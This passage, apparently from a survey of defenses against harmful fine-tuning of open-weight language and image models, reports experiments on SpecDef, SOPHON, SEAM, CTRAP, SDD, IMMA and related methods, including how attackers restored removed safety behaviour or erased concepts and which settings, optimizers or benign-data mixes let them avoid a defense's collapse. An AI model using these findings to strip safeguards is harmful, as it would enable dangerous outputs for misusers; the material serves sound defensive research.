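In the main experiments, SpecDef enlarged the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Scores on MMLU and three other ability tests changed by no more than one point, even when α was one billion.

The team then attacked Llama-3.1-8B by retraining an unlearned version on biology text and, separately, by fine-tuning the model on harmful answers from BeaverTails. They considered a run finished when the model scored above 0.60 on the harmful task or when its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, had doubled. They called this doubling "divergence" and counted it as a success for the defense. The table gives the average number of steps and the average final score over three runs, with the extent of divergence in brackets.

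| α | Biology, rate 10⁻⁶ | Biology, rate 10⁻⁵ | Harmful answers, rate 10⁻⁶ | Harmful answers, rate 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no SpecDef) | 120 steps, 0.62 | 26 steps, 0.66 | 293 steps, 0.62 | 63 steps, 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 176 steps, 0.42 (some runs) | 16 steps, 0.24 (all) | 33 steps, 0.67 (some runs) | 13 steps, 0.62 (some runs) |
| 10,000 | 13 steps, 0.20 (all) | 10 steps, 0.22 (all) | 13 steps, 0.62 (some runs) | 10 steps, 0.27 (some runs) |
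| 1,000,000 | 10 steps, 0.22 (all) | 10 steps, 0.20 (all) | 10 steps, 0.04 (all) | 10 steps, 0.03 (all) |

With the multiplier α at one million, every run in both attacks diverged and scored low. Lower multipliers were much less reliable against harmful fine-tuning. With α at 1,000 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the attack reached a high average score in 33 steps, about nine times faster than without the defense. With α at 10,000 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the three runs averaged 0.27, but their reported spread implies that one scored about 0.78.

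Rosati and colleagues expected some acceleration, since larger gradients speed up training as long as the steps remain stable. They recommend testing each model to find a large enough multiplier, because one that is too small can help the attacker.

The same thing happened with GPT-OSS-20B, which they attacked with LoRA. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the undefended model took 580 steps to reach the target score. With α at 1,000, the attack took an average of 16 steps and ended with a score of 0.67, although at least one run diverged. With α at 10,000, every run diverged at all three learning rates, and average scores were 0.26 or lower.

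An attacker might also choose an optimizer designed to cope with uneven curvature. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature for each weight and take smaller steps where it is high. Muon adjusts each matrix update so that its singular values are nearly equal, which prevents a few steep directions from dominating. The team used all three to retrain the unlearned Llama model on biology text:

- Sophia diverged in every run with α at 1,000, ending with average scores of 0.25 or lower.
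- AdaHessian averaged 0.47 at its lowest learning rate with α at 1,000, but diverged in every run at 10,000.
- Muon reached 0.62 in 140 steps with α at 1,000, compared with 316 steps without the defense. It diverged in every run only at 100,000, where average scores were still between 0.33 and 0.40.

Muon therefore required a larger multiplier than the other two, and its final scores suggest that some biology knowledge returned before the runs diverged.

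SpecDef slows or breaks fine-tuning for any purpose, because its compensating layers are just as sensitive to harmless data. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that later versions might tie the enlarged singular values to particular kinds of data, as Zheng and colleagues tried to do. Rosati's group also proves that an informed attacker can undo the defense by making the model larger, so they recommend such methods mainly for preventing accidental damage to safeguards. But people fine-tuning a model for legitimate work are the most likely to cause such damage, and SpecDef would probably stop their training too at the multipliers that reliably stopped the attacks.

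## Defenders' own experiments: models that lose their abilities when trained for harm

Self-destruction defenses aim to leave the attacker with a model that no longer refuses but cannot give a useful answer either. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe this in *SDD* as relaxing the goal of safety training. Developers usually want a model to refuse harmful requests, but a model that answers everything with nonsense also gives no harmful help.

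Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) adopted the same aim in *CTRAP* after finding that unlearning failed. They protected Llama-2-7b with NPO or RepNoise and then fine-tuned it on 500 harmful examples. Both defenses raised the harmful loss at first, but within about 400 steps it fell to roughly the level of an undefended model. They attribute the failure to the model's general ability to learn, which selective unlearning leaves intact, so they designed their defense to target that ability.

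### SOPHON and non-fine-tunable learning

In an earlier proposal, *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) called their goal "non-fine-tunable learning". The released model must still perform its original task well, but fine-tuning it for a restricted task must take at least about as much effort as training a new model from scratch, so that an attacker would gain nothing from the download. Like MLAC, SOPHON blocks chosen tasks. It does not try to ruin the whole model.

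Its training alternates between two loops. In the suppression loop, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on restricted data for 50 steps, measures the copy's error after each step, and updates the original weights to increase those errors. These simulated attacks vary in learning rate and batch size, and some start with a fresh final layer. The defender uses the same first-order shortcut as TAR. In the reinforcement loop, the defender trains the model on its original task to repair any damage. The main experiments repeated this cycle 800 times.

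Reversing the sign of the usual loss makes the suppression loop unstable. If a classifier gives the correct class a probability p, its loss is −log p, and the gradient with respect to that class's score is p − 1. As suppression succeeds and p falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the size of this gradient grows from 0.1 to 0.99, so the updates get larger just as they should be settling down. Deng and colleagues instead minimize

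−log(1 − p)

The gradient with respect to the same score is p, which shrinks from 0.9 to 0.01 over the same range.

A second loss pushes the model to give all C classes the same probability. Its gradient for class i is pᵢ − 1/C, which is also zero once the model reaches that target. This loss needs no labels, so it suppresses every way of classifying the restricted images, while the first loss suppresses only the labeled task. A defender could use the first loss to stop a model from guessing race from photographs of faces while still allowing other uses of those photographs.

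For diffusion models, which generate images by repeatedly predicting and removing noise, a third loss penalizes the squared size of the predicted noise. The model learns to predict no noise on restricted images, so it cannot remove the noise from them. With the ordinary losses, several training runs produced invalid numbers or sudden jumps, but Deng and colleagues report no instability in more than 200 uses of the two classification losses.

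The main test of SOPHON aimed to stop an image classifier trained on ten easy categories of photographs from learning CIFAR-10, a ten-category set of animals and vehicles that stood in for a forbidden task. After 20 passes through the CIFAR-10 data, the unprotected model reached 84.8% accuracy and a model trained from scratch reached 62.7%. The SOPHON model reached 15.2%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The protection lowered the classifier's accuracy on its original task from 99.6% to 96.2%.

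That attack used a simple momentum optimizer. With Adam and Adadelta, which adapt the step size for each weight, accuracy was still rising after 20 passes, and reached 75.6% and 78.8% respectively after 30 more. Deng and colleagues report that this was 10 to 13 points higher than training from scratch, although it took about ten times as many passes. The defense may have failed because the full attack ran for about 12,500 steps, while SOPHON's simulated attacks ran for only 50. An unfamiliar optimizer does not explain the failure, since the simulations used Adam.

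The diffusion model had learned to generate small images of everyday objects, and the restricted task was generating faces. After 20 passes through the face data, the SOPHON-protected model's error in predicting noise was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. The unprotected model reached 0.457 after a single pass. SOPHON raised the error on the original images only from 0.478 to 0.500.

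### SEAM and opposed gradients

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, developed SEAM, which trains the harmful and benign gradients to oppose each other.

Suppose the harmful gradient is (1, 0) and the benign gradient is (−0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.8. An attacker who takes a step of size s to lower the harmful loss moves the weights by (−s, 0). For a small step,

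change in harmful loss ≈ (1, 0) · (−s, 0) = −s

change in benign loss ≈ (−0.8, 0.6) · (−s, 0) = +0.8s

Each unit of reduction in the harmful loss therefore raises the benign loss by 0.8 units. With a cosine of 0, the benign loss would not change. But unless the cosine is exactly −1, some directions still lower the harmful loss without raising the benign loss. In this example, the best of them lowers the harmful loss by 0.6s. Training on harmful data alone would not follow that direction, but an attacker who also tries to preserve ordinary abilities might.

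SEAM minimizes

L_unlearn(θ) + αL_refuse(θ) + β cos(g_harm, g_benign)

L_unlearn raises the harmful loss before release, using RepNoise's layer-by-layer version of gradient ascent. The attacker then needs more training steps to bring it back down, and each extra step should do more damage to the model. L_refuse trains the model to refuse harmful requests and helps keep it fluent. The main experiments set α to 1 and β to 0.01.

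The cosine is built from gradients, so its own gradient involves second derivatives. Let a stand for harmful and b for benign data, let ĝ be a gradient rescaled to length 1, and let c be the cosine. The exact gradient of the cosine is

H_a d_a / ‖g_a‖ + H_b d_b / ‖g_b‖, where d_a = ĝ_b − cĝ_a and d_b = ĝ_a − cĝ_b

SEAM needs only the products of the Hessians H_a and H_b with d_a and d_b, which it estimates by moving the weights slightly and measuring how much the gradient changes:

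H_a d_a ≈ [g_a(θ + εd_a) − g_a(θ)] / ε

If a model has a single weight θ and its loss is θ³, the gradient is 3θ² and the second derivative at θ = 1 is 6. With ε = 0.001, the estimate is (3.006003 − 3) / 0.001, or 6.003. Wang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to ε, but if ε is too small, the two gradients are so close that computers round off their difference. They chose 0.001 after finding that 0.000001 and values of 0.01 or more weakened the defense or damaged the model before any attack. The cosine term roughly tripled the training time.

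They prepared Llama-2-7b-chat with 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 4,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca. Their standard attack trained the model for 250 steps on 1,000 other BeaverTails examples. The table gives averages over 20 runs. Harmfulness is a classifier's score from 0 to 100, and ability is the average score on four tests, including MMLU. Before the attacks, both models scored about 5 for harmfulness and 51 for ability.

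| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Ability, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

SEAM protects the model in two ways, depending on the attack's learning rate. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the attacked model still wrote coherent refusals, so the attack had mostly failed to change its behavior. At 10⁻⁴, the model scored low on harmfulness because it could only produce strings of words such as "to" and "the". The cosine term causes this collapse. When Wang and colleagues cut the term's weight, β, to 0.0001, the attack at 10⁻⁴ raised harmfulness to 67.5 and left ability at 47.3.

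SEAM's developers count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its ability stays above 30. By that standard, no attack in their main series succeeded against Llama-2, whether it used 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples, full-parameter fine-tuning or LoRA. Three attacks elsewhere in the paper did succeed. Llama-3.2-3B reached a harmfulness of 17.5 with an ability of 40.4 at one learning rate, and Llama-3.1-8B reached a harmfulness of 12.6 with an ability of 35.5 at another. When the developers trained Llama-2 with SEAM on half of the BeaverTails categories and attacked it with the rest, the mildest attack produced a harmfulness of 11.7 with an ability of 49.7.

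These failures are narrow, since the undefended versions scored 77.4, 78.0 and 27.1 for harmfulness in the same three tests. SEAM also lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's ability score more at release, from 61.5 to 55.2, and gave almost no protection against a weight edit that requires no training.

### CTRAP and SDD

CTRAP specifies what the ruined model should do, which is to repeat one word. The defender takes a single simulated harmful step and trains the original weights so that the model after that step outputs a fixed token e, whatever the preceding text:

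L_align(θ) + λL_collapse(θ − α∇L_harm(θ))

L_collapse is the average of −log p(e) over ordinary dialogue, so it is low when the model almost always outputs e. In the examples Yi and colleagues give, an attacked model begins a sentence and then repeats "error". Each update requires three gradient computations, and preparing the model took 2.8 times as long as standard safety training.

Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for companies that sell fine-tuning, so they assumed the company would choose the training settings. All their attacks used LoRA and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, with 20 passes through 100 to 500 harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of prompts and answers that a moderation model classified as harmful.

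| Harmful examples | Gemma2-9B, undefended | Gemma2-9B, CTRAP | Llama2-7B, undefended | Llama2-7B, CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 13.0 | 2.2 |
| 300 | 43.8 | 2.5 | 36.4 | 2.7 |
| 400 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 44.0 | 12.8 |
| 500 | 65.5 | 11.3 | 52.6 | 30.7 |

On Qwen2-7B, the rate with 500 examples was 1.6%, compared with 36.7% without the defense. The tables contain no test of general ability after harmful training, so these figures do not show how capable the attacked models were. A plot of the collapse loss does not show this either, because Yi and colleagues describe the loss as rising when the collapse begins, but by their formula it should fall.

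CTRAP also depends on a well-chosen size for its simulated step, α. In a test with 100 harmful examples, the rate was 2.2% when α was 0.1, but 12.2% when α was 0.01 and 10.5% when it was 1.

SDD (self-degraded defense) uses ordinary fine-tuning, with no simulated attack or special loss. Chen and colleagues paired 8,000 harmful requests with well-written answers to unrelated questions and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. They chose the answers at random, then used a text-similarity model to replace any that were too similar to the request. In one pair, a request about bullying a child online comes with a passage about J. K. Rowling.

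Chen and colleagues reason that when an attacker trains a model to give harmful answers, whatever it would otherwise have said becomes less likely. An ordinary model would have refused, so the attacker loses only refusals. But an SDD model responds to harmful requests with fluent, informative writing, and they expect that suppressing it will damage the model's writing in general.

Harmful training lowers the probability of those passages after harmful requests, but it does not follow that good answers to other requests also become less likely. That depends on how much the two kinds of answer share inside the model. Chen and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of learning, that harmful training can reduce general ability under some conditions, but they do not prove that SDD creates those conditions.

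The experiments are more persuasive. After training on 10 to 100 harmful examples, ordinary Llama-2-7b-chat gave answers with the worst possible harm grade 50% to 80% of the time. The SDD version never did, although its average grades show that some of its answers were still partly harmful. Its general ability depended on the kind of fine-tuning:

| Llama-2-7b-chat with SDD | MMLU | OpenBookQA (science questions) |
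|---|---|---|
| At release | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| After benign fine-tuning | 49.1 | 35.0 |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 29.3 | 13.8 |

The comparison doesn't include the undefended model's scores after the same harmful training, so it is unclear how much of the drop SDD caused. SEAM's undefended models lost almost no ability under attack, which makes the defense the more likely cause here too, but a high learning rate can also ruin an undefended model.

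Even without an attack, a model trained with SDD answers a harmful request with an irrelevant passage instead of declining. To fix this, Chen and colleagues trained a variant that states a refusal before giving the irrelevant passage. They report that it refuses explicitly more often than the original and resists harmful training about as well.

### Whether the collapse lasts

SEAM works only if its gradients stay opposed as harmful training changes the weights. Wang and colleagues plotted the gradients for the released model and found the intended opposition in several layers, but these plots do not show whether it persists during an attack.

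To test persistence, they trained the SEAM model for much longer at a low learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Its harmfulness was 6.3 after 2,500 steps, 9.9 after 12,500 and 0.0 after 50,000, while its ability fell from 45.5 to 39.2 and then to 25.7. The model did eventually collapse, which suggests that the coupling survives many small steps. But at 12,500 steps, harmfulness was just below the threshold of 10 and ability was well above 30. They give no scores between 12,500 and 50,000 steps, so the model may have been both harmful and useful at some point in between, and an attacker can stop training at any time. CTRAP's results on Llama, where harmfulness rose steeply with more data, suggest the same risk, and Zloczower and colleagues later found that longer training made both CTRAP and SDD models more harmful.

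Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a collapsed model by training it for 50 passes on 10,000 examples that were benign, harmful or an even mix. Its ability score never rose above 25.8, about half the original. They estimate that the repair attempts used 50 times as much computation as the attack. But an attacker who ruins one copy doesn't need to repair it, because they still have the downloaded file and can start again with gentler settings.

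### Mixing in benign data

An attacker can try to prevent the collapse by mixing benign examples into the harmful training data. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing part of the harmful data with Alpaca examples. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the undefended model scored 76.6 for harmfulness and the SEAM model scored 9.5. The SEAM model's ability score was 50.8, almost unchanged from before the attack. The benign examples had therefore prevented the collapse, and the low harmfulness score came from SEAM's ordinary resistance to harmful learning.

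In a second test, Wang and colleagues kept the harmful data and added a penalty for losing performance on Alpaca. As they increased the weight of the penalty from 0 to 0.2, the SEAM model's harmfulness rose from 3.1 to 9.4 and its ability from 42.7 to 44.6. Both experiments ended just short of the threshold of 10, with harmfulness still increasing, so it is unclear what a larger share of harmful data or a heavier penalty would do. Harmfulness scores at the four nonzero settings were nearly identical across the two tests (5.5, 5.5, 9.1 and 9.5 in the first, and 5.5, 5.5, 9.1 and 9.4 in the second), an odd coincidence for two such different attacks. Wang and colleagues list attacks that preserve the model's abilities as a subject for further research.

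CTRAP's mixed-data tests combined harmful examples with the task of labeling movie reviews as positive or negative. When a quarter of the data was harmful, 5.0% of the CTRAP-defended Llama model's answers were harmful, compared with 30.2% for the undefended model and 3.9% for Booster, a defense that does not rely on collapse. On Gemma, the rates were 3.3% with CTRAP, 28.4% with no defense and 19.4% with Booster. Labeling needs only a one-word answer, so it may do less to preserve a model's general abilities than Alpaca's varied instructions would.

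### Legitimate fine-tuning

The inventors found little sign that their defenses ruin models fine-tuned on ordinary data. After fine-tuning, SEAM's accuracy was within half a point of the undefended model's when classifying reviews and news, and was 17.3% on school math, compared with 18.8% for the undefended model. Averaged across three models, CTRAP's accuracy matched that of the undefended models on math and was 0.7 points lower on news. SDD's scores rose slightly after training on user conversations with a chatbot, as the table above shows.

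Legitimate users are most at risk when their data resembles an attacker's. Wang and colleagues tested this case by training SEAM on 2,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous, each with a suitable answer. Its ability score rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and its rate of wrongly refusing safe requests fell from 16% to 8%. The mixed-data results are also reassuring, since a dataset in which a fifth of the examples were harmful did not trigger the collapse at the one learning rate they tried. But a company that trains a model to imitate scammers to test its fraud filters would need far more harmful text than that. Its gradients could closely resemble an attacker's, and the defense cannot distinguish the two by purpose.

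## Defenders' own experiments on image generators

As with language models, people misuse open-weight image generators such as Stable Diffusion by fine-tuning them to copy an artist's style without consent, depict a real person or produce sexual images.

A diffusion model learns to make images by predicting noise that its developer has added to training pictures. For an image x with a description c, the training loss is

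L(x, c; θ) = average of ‖ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − ε‖²

where ε is the added noise, t sets how much of it there is, x_t is the noisy image and ε_θ is the model's prediction of the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little of what it predicts at each step. Its cross-attention layers connect the words of the prompt to the emerging image. A user can teach it a new style or person by lowering the same loss on a few example images. LoRA does this with small added matrices. DreamBooth changes the model's own weights until a made-up word produces the new subject, and Textual Inversion trains only the numbers that represent that word.

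### Why erasing a concept is not enough

Developers can try to remove a concept from an image model before release. One common method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), compares the original model's noise prediction for the concept with its prediction for an empty prompt, ∅. It then trains the model to predict

ε(x_t, ∅) − η[ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

so that the concept's name steers the picture away from the concept. This changes the model's response to particular words, but much of what it needs to draw the concept remains. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, argue that harmless concepts such as "skin" make nudity easier to relearn.

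Fine-tuning can restore erased content very quickly. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) found that a model from which they had erased Van Gogh's style regained it within 100 fine-tuning steps. They concluded that an attacker faced essentially the same task as with an ordinary model. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can also bring erased content back. It proposes putting the safeguard in a separate LoRA patch, which the user removes before fine-tuning and reattaches afterward. That could help a careful user or a company selling fine-tuning, but an attacker would leave the patch off.

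### IMMA

Zheng and Yeh (2023) proposed *IMMA*, which prepares a model so that adapters learn a chosen concept badly. Earlier tools such as Glaze and Mist instead protect pictures, by making changes that are too small to see but disrupt training. Artists have to apply those tools before publishing their work, whereas IMMA puts the burden on the model's developer.

IMMA solves two nested problems:

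max over θ in S of L_A(x_I, c; θ, φ*), where φ* = argmin over φ of L_A(x_A, c; θ, φ)

A is the adaptation method, L_A is its loss, and φ is the set of values it trains. The lower-level problem is to adapt the model to concept c using images x_A. The upper-level problem is to find weights θ that leave the loss high on other images of the concept, x_I, even after that adaptation. S limits the defender's changes to the cross-attention layers.

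Like MLAC, IMMA reverses the sign of the attacker's loss. It approximates the lower-level problem with one gradient step per round, but each round continues from the adapter's previous values, so the simulated attack gradually strengthens. If the adapter and the defender train the same weights, IMMA keeps the adapted values and applies the defender's update to them. Without either of these details, the model could still learn the forbidden concept. Raising the loss directly, without simulating adaptation, ruined the model's ability to learn other subjects.

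Zheng and Yeh tested two kinds of attack. In the first, they used LoRA to retrain ESD-erased models on eight artistic styles, ten kinds of object and nudity. In the second, they used Textual Inversion, DreamBooth and a LoRA version of DreamBooth to teach the model specific objects from four to six photographs of each.

They compared the resulting images with reference images using three measures. LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person, and they subtracted it from 1 to obtain a similarity. CLIP and DINO are neural networks that turn each image into a list of numbers, and the cosine between two lists measures similarity. If M_without and M_with are the similarities to the references after an attack on the unprotected and immunized models, the similarity gap ratio is

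(M_without − M_with) / M_without

A fall from 0.60 to 0.45, for example, gives a ratio of 25%. The apparent protection depends heavily on the measure. For the eight styles, the ratio was 16% to 31% with LPIPS, 15% to 40% with DINO and only 1% to 9% with CLIP.

The object tests are easier to interpret because an image classifier can check whether the object appears. After LoRA training, the classifier recognized the erased object in 45.5% of images from unprotected models and 2.2% of images from IMMA models. But IMMA also damaged the model at release. Recognition of the other nine objects fell from 70.6% to 49.3%, and when the target was a garbage truck, recognition of the others fell from 63.8% to 25.5%. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this limitation.

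IMMA gave the least protection against DreamBooth. The average gap ratio, measured with DINO, was 12% for DreamBooth, 28% for DreamBooth with LoRA, and 37% for Textual Inversion. For a chair and a lighthouse, the DreamBooth ratio was negative, so the immunized model produced closer copies than the unprotected one.

### Several concepts at once

IMMA protects against one concept at a time, but a developer would want to block many. *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (Zheng and Yeh, 2024) extended it to groups of two or three concepts with a method called MIMA. MIMA adapts a separate copy of the model to each concept by one gradient step, merges the copies, and changes the original weights to raise the merged model's loss on every concept.

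MIMA merges the cross-attention matrices that process the prompt by solving a small optimization problem. Each merged matrix must reproduce each copy's output for that copy's concept while staying close to the original on ordinary prompts. MIMA averages all the other weights. The merge has an exact formula, so the defender can compute how changing the original weights would affect the merged model without the first-order approximation that TAR uses.

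The table compares the two methods' object tests, using the percentage of images in which a classifier recognized the object.

| Method | Target after attack, unprotected | Target after attack, immunized | Other objects at release, before and after immunization |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA, one object | 45.5% | 2.2% | 70.6% → 49.3% |
| MIMA, three objects | 39.0% | 1.4% | 81.7% → 77.1% |

MIMA appears to do much less damage to other objects, but the experiments started from different erasure methods, which may explain part of the difference. A fairer comparison is with a version of IMMA trained on all three concepts together, which left the targets recognizable in 15.6% of images. MIMA also resisted four personalization methods to some degree, with gap ratios of 14% to 29% on DINO and 3% to 7% on CLIP. Zheng and Yeh measured these ratios after only 40 training steps. Three concepts are also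 far fewer than a public model would need to block.

### Meta-unlearning

Gao and colleagues aimed for a partial form of self-destruction, in which relearning an erased concept damages the harmless concepts related to it. The defender simulates a harmful fine-tuning run, which changes the weights from θ to θ′, and then minimizes

−L_harm(θ′) − ζ[L_retain(θ′) − L_retain(θ)]

Here L_harm is the loss on images of the erased concept, L_retain is the loss on images the model should still be able to make, and ζ balances the two goals. For one small step of size τ, this is approximately

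−L_harm(θ) + τ‖∇L_harm‖² + τζ ∇L_harm · ∇L_retain

The second term favors a small harmful gradient, as Booster does. The third favors opposed gradients, as SEAM later did for language models.

They added this objective to several erasure methods and fine-tuned the resulting Stable Diffusion 1.4 models on sexual or harmless images. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of generated images that contained nudity, first with ordinary erasure and then with meta-unlearning. For the original model, the figure was 97.2%. UCE edits the cross-attention matrices by formula, and RECE repeatedly searches for text representations that would bring the concept back and erases those too.

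| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | 50 harmful steps | 300 harmful steps | 300 harmless steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, all layers | 6.3 / 0.0 | 32.4 / 2.1 | 55.6 / 33.1 | 14.8 / 5.6 |
| Self-distillation | 1.4 / 0.0 | 33.1 / 20.4 | 54.2 / 48.6 | 18.3 / 7.8 |
| UCE | 16.9 / 1.4 | 36.6 / 24.7 | 36.6 / 25.4 | 26.8 / 4.2 |
| RECE | 4.9 / 4.2 | 16.2 / 7.0 | 22.5 / 13.4 | 7.8 / 5.6 |

Meta-unlearning lowered the score in every case, but mostly it delayed the attack. With ESD, the protected model scored roughly the same after 300 steps as the ordinary erased model had after 50. The choice of erasure method also mattered a lot. After 300 harmful steps, RECE without meta-unlearning scored lower than the other three methods with meta-unlearning. The results for harmless data are more encouraging, since they concern users who don't want to undo the erasure.

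The evidence for self-destruction is limited. Gao and colleagues asked one model for a picture of a "woman" after each of the first 12 steps of harmful training. The picture after the first step had no human features. Later pictures increasingly showed a woman, though their quality stayed fairly low. The damage to the related concept therefore began to reverse with further training.

### Later work on durable erasure

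Abdalla and colleagues developed GIFT because IMMA made models worse at generating harmless concepts. GIFT alternates between training the whole image network on safe images and updating its cross-attention layers against harmful ones. The update against harmful images raises the loss on them and pushes the network's activations toward random noise, an idea taken from RepNoise. The noise has the same mean and variance as the activations it replaces, which is meant to keep the weights from moving too far. Like IMMA, GIFT has two nested optimization problems, but its lower-level problem preserves safe images instead of simulating an attack.

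GIFT is a compromise between protection and usefulness. On 26 objects, its resistance generally fell between that of an undefended model and IMMA, but it preserved other concepts much better. It blocked Van Gogh's style only until about step 600. After that, the model produced near copies of the training paintings but could not apply the style to a new subject such as a cat, so an attacker would not yet get new pictures in that style.

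*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced an attack, DiMRA, that reversed leading erasure methods based on fine-tuning. It then proposed a new method, DiMUM, and reported that DiMUM withstood DiMRA better while preserving image quality. Greater resistance to one attack does not establish that the unlearning is "irreversible", as the title puts it.

### SpecDef's comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4

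In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues compared IMMA with their own defense, SpecDef, which raises curvature to make fine-tuning unstable. They trained adapters on sexual content, generated 205 images from each model, and counted nudity detections. A single image can contain several detections.

| Model | Nudity detections | Images with nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 346 | 205 |
| Erased with ESD | 59 | 32 |
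| Erased, after LoRA training | 311 | 119 |
| IMMA, after LoRA training | 128 | 62 |
| SpecDef, after LoRA training | 0 | 0 |

The attack brought the erased model's detections back to 90% of the original number, although they were concentrated in 58% of the images. This was a harder test than the IMMA paper's own, in which LoRA training left the unprotected erased model's detections about 60% below the original count, so IMMA had less relearning to prevent.

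SpecDef's zero doesn't show that the image generator still works after the attack, because a nudity detector would give the same score to harmless pictures and to static. Rosati and colleagues again count a collapsed model as a success. SpecDef keeps a model's outputs the same at release, so an erased model with SpecDef should still produce about 59 detections before an attack. If training on sexual images reduced that number to zero, the training probably broke the generator.

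In a second test, the team erased Van Gogh's style and trained adapters to restore it. The style returned within 10 epochs (passes through the training data) despite IMMA, but similarity to his paintings stayed low for all 50 epochs with SpecDef. Yet Zheng and Yeh had found a steady benefit from IMMA over 20 epochs, and Abdalla and colleagues found that an IMMA model kept producing pure noise when fine-tuned on Van Gogh. Different attack settings may explain the conflict, as they often did for language models. All three results come from teams with their own defense to promote, and the SpecDef team had no particular reason to find IMMA's best settings.

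### Differences from language models

Harm is narrower and easier to score in most of these image experiments than in chatbot tests. A classifier can recognize a parachute, and a detector can count naked bodies, whereas judging whether a chatbot's instructions would help someone build a weapon takes expertise. The image scores still depend on arbitrary choices. For instance, Zheng and Yeh set their nudity detector's confidence threshold at 0.05, so it counts even very doubtful detections.

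The defender also has to choose each narrow target in advance, because IMMA and MIMA need example images of every style or object they block. A developer could collect paintings by famous artists, but it would not have photographs of every private person someone might want to depict. Blocking sexual content in general would cover some of those cases, but not fake pictures of a person at a crime scene.

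The cost to legitimate users is also harder to avoid. Adapters are the everyday tool for putting a pet, a product or an original character into generated pictures. The immunization criteria treat trainability as optional, but an image model that cannot learn new subjects would lose much of its appeal. Zheng and Yeh measured whether IMMA affected permitted subjects less than the blocked one, using the ratio

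(M_other − M_target) / M_other

where each M is the similarity between images made with and without IMMA after adaptation. The average was positive for all three adaptation methods. However, the ratio is 25% whether the two similarities are 0.8 and 0.6 or 0.4 and 0.3, so a good score is compatible with serious damage to permitted subjects. Abdalla and colleagues report that IMMA does impair benign fine-tuning. SpecDef, which disrupts fine-tuning for any purpose, would probably impair it more.

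## Comparative experiments: removed knowledge against trained refusal

Refusal training changes whether a model answers a harmful request but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) argue in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that harmful fine-tuning therefore often removes the refusals without teaching the model anything new. If a model never learned the information, an attacker has to find it and train the model on it.

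Restoring removed knowledge should take far more data than undoing trained refusal. Refusal is a single behavior that applies to every kind of request, and Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to weaken it on hundreds of new requests. Facts are more independent of each other. A model that learns one fact about a virus can rarely infer others from it, so the attacker's data must cover much of the knowledge they want to restore.

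Tests of trained refusal fit this account. Hossain and colleagues made all 21 models they tested comply with harmful requests without much loss of general ability. They treat safeguards that rely on a model lacking harmful knowledge as a separate approach and do not test them.

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model, but the result is often closer to refusal. It applies a short period of extra training to a model that already has the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that more fine-tuning can quickly revive those abilities. One way to detect hidden knowledge is to train the model on data that does not contain the missing facts. If the model recovers the facts anyway, they were still in its weights.

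Che and colleagues (2025) compared defenses in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. O'Brien and colleagues report that circuit breaking held up best in that comparison, but they also list the paper among those showing that existing defenses can be undone within several hundred steps or fewer. The paper's longest fine-tuning attack on biology knowledge ran for 16 steps and used at most 128 different examples, so wherever fine-tuning restored unlearned knowledge, it did so within 16 steps. So few examples could hardly have taught a model biology from scratch.

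### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning about biological weapons in the first place. They removed related text from the pretraining data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from random weights.

Their filter has two stages. To build the first, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 biology papers that specialists had marked as relevant to weapons. They kept 6,178 terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in these papers rather than in general biology papers. Any document containing at least two of these terms went to the second stage, where a small classifier estimated whether the text was really about the dangerous topics. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

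The "strong" filter skips the classifier and discards every document the word list flags. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents (about 34.5 million of 410 million). In a labeled test set, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. The "weak" filter also uses only the word list for most of pretraining, but adds the classifier in the final phase, when the model trains on a smaller and more scientific collection. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens in total, so filtering did not shorten training.

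The table shows the results before any attack. The first three columns are versions of the biology part of WMDP. One leaves out 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. Individually, those models scored between 50% and 55% this way. The cloze version measures the probability the tested model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the choices together.

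| Pretraining data | All questions | Without shortcut questions | Cloze version | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
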